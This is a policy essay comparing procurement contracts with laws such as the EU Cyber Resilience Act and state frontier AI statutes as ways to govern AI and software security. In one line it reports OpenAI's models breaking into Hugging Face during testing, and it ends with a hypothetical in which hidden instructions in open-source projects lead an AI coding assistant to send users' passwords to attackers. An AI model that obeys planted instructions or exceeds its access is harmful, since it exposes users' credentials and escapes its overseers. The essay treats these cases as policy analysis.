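Her main example is OpenAI's agreement with the defence department. OpenAI published some of the wording but not the full text, and did not say whether the deal was an ordinary FAR contract, an "other transaction" or an arrangement through another contractor. The type of deal determines how the parties settle disputes. Under a FAR contract, the vendor usually has to keep working while it pursues a claim, and if it wins months or years later, it normally gets money. Under an other transaction, the vendor has only the dispute process the two sides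 negotiated.

Three days after announcing the deal, following a public backlash, OpenAI added a ban on the system being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". If an analyst asked the system to summarise a foreign suspect's messages and the summary revealed the travel plans of twenty Americans, the department could reply that it had not intended to watch them. The ban also applies "consistent with applicable laws", which the department is the first to interpret. OpenAI could challenge that interpretation only after the fact, and ending the contract would withdraw the product but not undo the surveillance.

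Tillipman thinks OpenAI's technical safeguards may protect people better than the contract's wording does, because the company runs the model in its own cloud and can block a request as it arrives. But the department's January 2026 strategy calls for models without vendor limits on lawful use, and the published terms do not settle whether the safeguards or the strategy would prevail. She concludes that Congress and the courts should decide questions such as surveillance and lethal targeting.

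Albert Sanchez-Graells of the University of Bristol similarly argues in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* that the British government wrongly relies on "regulation by contract" to control how public bodies buy and use AI.

Most of Tillipman's case concerns limits on what a government does with AI. A security condition limits what the vendor does, and the government wants to enforce it. Tillipman (2026) recognises this difference in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, calling purchasing weak at constraining the government but very effective at making suppliers comply. Her objections therefore don't all apply equally to security conditions.

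### Companies and models outside the contract

A purchase contract can affect companies that didn't sign it. A contractor that builds a product on another company's model can face a False Claims Act lawsuit if a failure in the model makes the contractor's promises false, so it has good reason to include the government's terms in its agreement with the model's maker. Some agencies require contractors to pass terms on. The Energy Department's 2026 clause on "unbiased" AI, for example, applies to subcontractors at every level. But a developer that sells nothing to federal contractors doesn't have to follow these terms.

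Contracts also leave much of a developer's internal work unregulated. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during the company's own testing, so GSA's AI clause, which applies where government data is used, would not have covered the incident. A contract can regulate a supplier's internal work, as CMMC does for defence contractors' networks, but only if the supplier wants the contract.

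A June 2026 executive order may let the government use purchasing to influence AI models that are not yet on sale. It sets up a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that it does not authorise a licensing requirement, but Tillipman expects agencies to make the process less voluntary. An agency could score participants higher when comparing offers, and later refuse offers from everyone else.

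Open-weight models are even harder to regulate through a purchase contract. If researchers find a hidden dangerous behaviour in a model that 50,000 people have downloaded, the parks agency can make its contractor switch to another model, but it has no power over the other copies. A law can set conditions that the developer must meet before publishing the weights, which a contract with one customer can hardly do, but no law can recall the files afterwards.

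### Money after the damage

An agency can do more about a vendor that breaks a security term than a vendor can do about a government that misuses its product. The agency can refuse a delivery, withhold payment or suspend an AI assistant while the damage is still small. The objection that remedies come too late is therefore weaker for security terms than for Tillipman's surveillance example.

People harmed by a break-in are usually worse off than the agency, because they are not parties to the contract. If visitors' addresses leak through the surname box in the booking program, the agency might recover money from the booking company, but the visitors and the private campsites that use the same program have no claim under that contract.

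### Hidden terms and changing governments

Contract terms can be public. GSA published its AI clause in draft and took comments on it, and anyone can read FedRAMP's rules. Defence agreements are harder to see, and under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency will decide which models count as "covered frontier models" using a classified benchmark with an undisclosed threshold. A company that lost a contract because of this label could challenge the agency's scoring, but perhaps not the classified test.

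Tillipman accepts that the test questions must stay secret, since developers would otherwise train their models to pass. She proposes a public method, accredited outside testers and a classified annex for threat details. She would leave the public standards to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that has tested frontier models since 2024. A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments for now.

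A new administration can also cancel its predecessor's purchasing rules, as OMB did with the secure software attestation in January 2026. But Tillipman points out that some federal security programs have outlasted the presidents who started them. FedRAMP began as OMB guidance in 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022, after agencies and vendors had relied on its certificates for a decade. Little had come to depend on the attestation form in its 16 months, and no statute protected it.

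Laws can be vulnerable too. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But challenging a law in court or repealing it takes longer than issuing a memorandum, and both happen in public.

### Who can test a model?

Most agencies cannot judge for themselves how dangerous a new model's hacking abilities are, because they lack the specialists, test systems and classified threat information. The defence department is asking its buyers to use more judgement even as their numbers fall. *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026) describes how the department's January strategy lets a Barrier Removal Board waive testing and oversight steps. The strategy also makes "model objectivity" a main purchasing criterion without explaining how to measure it, while retirements, buyouts and layoffs have reduced the staff who would have to apply it.

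State agencies are in a similar position. According to the abstract of a study presented at the Law and Technology Workshop, their AI contracts are weak because of limited bargaining power, poor information and generic templates. The Federation of American Scientists analysed more than 600 state contracts and found a median value of about $1 million. If two specialists who could test a model cost $400,000 a year, their salaries would equal 40 percent of the value of a one-year contract of that size.

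Passing a law doesn't produce those specialists either. New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The law it will administer takes effect on 1 January 2027. Buyers and regulators could save money by sharing a central testing team. GSA and CAISI took a step towards this in March 2026, when CAISI agreed to help evaluate the AI products on USAi, the platform where federal agencies try them.

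### Buying first and legislating later

Supporters of using procurement reply that governments can act through contracts while legislatures are still debating. GSA took seven months to go from the first draft of its AI clause to a mandatory version. The European Union proposed its Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022 and will not apply all of it until December 2027.

The speed of purchasing depends on the instrument, though. It is fastest when agencies use deviations and memoranda, which are also the easiest instruments to cancel. The FAR rule on secure software has stalled, although Biden ordered it 16 months before the EU proposed its act, which already requires vendors to report attacks. Laws can also move quickly. California introduced, passed and began applying its frontier AI law within about a year.

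A second advantage is that agencies can try a requirement and then revise it, as GSA did with its clause. But agencies learn little from a trial if they don't measure the results, and neither the federal Windows settings nor the attestation form came with a way to measure them.

Purchasing can also help lead to a law, as GSA's car standards did in the 1960s. Tillipman adds the example of Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document how accessible their products were, and other large customers began to ask for the same documents. Vendors found it cheaper to build one accessible product than to maintain a separate federal version. Because Section 508 is itself a statute, the example is better evidence for purchasing backed by law than for contracts alone. Tillipman gives no figures on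 how much Section 508 contributed to this change, and disability laws that apply to private companies probably played a part.

Defence purchasing could have an even earlier effect, because armed forces often order equipment before it exists. Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, makes this argument in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026). Engineers choose a system's architecture, training data, tests and controls for human operators early on, and changing them later is difficult and expensive. She recommends that armed forces make compliance with the laws of war a condition of bidding, award extra points for qualities such as traceability, and use contracts to oblige the maker to accept a new legal review after major updates. If several large countries set similar criteria, manufacturers would have a reason to apply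 them to everything they sell.

This argument is persuasive for a drone or a targeting system that an army commissions. It is much less persuasive for a general-purpose model, which a developer trains mainly for private customers and offers to the army afterwards. Allenhöfer gives no example of a product whose design changed in this way. She regards purchasing as an interim measure and a complement to binding rules, which she considers essential.

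### The EU's rules for every seller

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not the customer is a government. It exempts products made exclusively for defence or national security, as well as products such as cars and medical devices that have their own rules. It covers a product's online functions if the product needs them to work and they were designed by the manufacturer or under its responsibility. It generally does not cover services that customers use only through a website. The Act would therefore cover the booking program if the parks agency installed it on its own servers, but probably not if the company ran it as a cloud service.

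From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must list the main components in a software bill of materials (SBOM), fix flaws "without delay" and provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Makers of ordinary products may assess their own compliance, while makers of operating systems, firewalls and some other sensitive products must follow stricter procedures. Products first sold before that date are exempt unless the maker substantially modifies them.

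National authorities can order a correction or take a product off the market, and their inspectors may buy products under a false identity to test them. Fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. By comparison, Illumina's American settlement was about 0.2 percent of its revenue.

One duty already applies, including to older products. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The timetable is the same for severe security incidents, except that the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a platform that also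 opened on 11 September. The authorities can therefore learn of an attack before a patch exists, whereas CISA's catalog usually lists a flaw only when customers can do something about it.

Enforcement is weaker for now. The act's article on fines does not appear to apply until December 2027, 15 months after the reporting duty began, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026). Even then, small companies will not face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The reports are not public, so customers cannot use them to compare vendors.

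The act also helps public buyers directly. EU countries must ensure that their agencies, when buying a product, consider whether it complies with the act, including how well the maker handles vulnerabilities. Countries may add stricter requirements for particular purposes. A small town that could never test a booking program can ask for the manufacturer's declaration that it complies, and a maker that signs a false declaration could face action from a regulator as well as from the customer.

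### Three state laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These "large frontier developers" must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, whether or not they sell to a government. State lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

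| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Distinctive duty | Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation | Large developers register with a state office | Independent audits from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
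| Who can seek the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Ordinary purchase contracts do not give a government information about AI developers comparable to what California and New York require by law. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York's limit drops to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the State Senate's text of the law. New York also requires large developers to send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

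The definition of an incident is narrow. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the theft of model weights counts if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had quietly copied its weights. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, through means such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. California's legislators narrowed their bill by limiting some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, and they cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

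A $1 million fine is small for these companies. Anthropic, with annual revenue of about $67 billion, takes in that much in roughly eight minutes. The EU act's maximum fine, 2.5 percent of turnover, would be almost $1.7 billion for Anthropic. The state laws rely more on publicity than on fines, but incident reports are exempt from public records laws in California and New York. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), still considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws make developers publish safety commitments that an attorney general can enforce, which no federal contract has done for the industry as a whole, but they set no deadline for fixing ordinary security flaws.

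### Making vendors pay for flaws

Customers could also sue vendors for the damage that flaws cause. Software licences usually exclude or cap the vendor's liability, so in the United States such lawsuits rarely get far. Biden's 2023 cybersecurity strategy promised a liability law, with protection for vendors that develop software carefully, but Congress has not passed one.

In the best-known plan, James Dempsey proposed a list of mistakes that no product should contain, such as a default password that customers cannot change. Vendors would be liable for harm caused by anything on the list. Vendors that followed detailed best practices would have a safe harbour from lawsuits, and those that avoided the listed mistakes but fell short of the best practices would have to defend their choices in court.

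Lipner argued that the list would be either too short to matter or impossible to obey. Many serious flaws come from small coding errors that even good tools miss. He also thought that no general standard could define the safe harbour. Microsoft's 168-page manual for secure development from 2011 listed 32 memory-error warnings that programmers had to fix, but they came from one tool that Microsoft has since replaced. He expected an "avalanche" of lawsuits that would move money from engineers to lawyers.

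His objection to the safe harbour is strong, but his objection to the list is weaker because even a short list would make the crudest mistakes expensive, including for vendors with no government customers. The attestations he preferred are no longer required.

A 2024 EU directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product whose maker is liable if it is defective. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim for injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files without proving that the maker was careless. Public agencies and companies cannot claim for their own losses under the directive.

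### A flaw in an AI coding tool

Suppose a toolmaker sells an AI coding assistant that programmers install on their laptops. The assistant reads a project's files, writes code and runs commands, using a frontier model that the toolmaker rents from a large AI developer. At 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December 2026, the toolmaker learns that attackers are hiding instructions in free software projects online. When a programmer downloads one, the assistant follows the instructions and sends the programmer's saved passwords to the attackers. The victims include programmers at the parks agency, the booking company and a bank in Texas, and a web designer in Munich. All of them use the same version of the assistant.

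| Rule | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| GSA's AI clause | Nobody automatically | The agency may suspend the tool |
| CISA's directive | The parks agency | Fix the flaw within 3 or 14 days if CISA adds it to the catalog |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The toolmaker | Warn the authorities by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, send details by 9 a.m. on Thursday and inform affected users |
| State frontier AI laws | Probably nobody | Nothing, unless the consequences are catastrophic or someone is hurt |
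| No applicable rule | Nobody | Nothing |

The parks agency has to hear about the flaw before it can suspend the assistant, and the seven-day notice in GSA's clause does not apply because the toolmaker has not changed its product. The agency could have added its own contract term requiring, for example, notice within 24 hours and a patch within 14 days. The bank and the web designer would then probably get the patch too.

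That term would still not apply to the booking company, which bought the assistant for its own programmers. Attackers with passwords stolen from the company could change the booking program before delivery, as the Russian intruders did with SolarWinds' software. To cover this risk, the agency's contract with the booking company would need a term on how the company protects its development tools.

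The EU act requires the toolmaker to report because it sells the assistant in Europe, even if it is an American company. If it releases a patch on 14 December, its final report is due by 28 December. The act does not yet set a deadline for the patch itself. The duty to fix flaws without delay starts in December 2027 and will not cover this version unless the toolmaker substantially modifies it. If a researcher had found the flaw before any attacker used it, the toolmaker would not have to report it.

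The state laws do not apply to the toolmaker because it did not train the model. They do cover the model's developer, but stolen passwords alone are not a critical safety incident. Even if the theft led to a disaster that counted as one, the developer would have to report it, and the repair would still depend on the toolmaker.

Suppose a volunteer had written the assistant to run on a small open-weight model that the programmer downloads, and had given it away. The volunteer has no contract with anyone, does not supply the tool commercially and has not trained a frontier model. The parks agency can still delete the assistant from its laptops, and must deal with the flaw if CISA lists it. The volunteer might publish a fix the same evening, but the bank in Texas would have to find out about the fix on its own.
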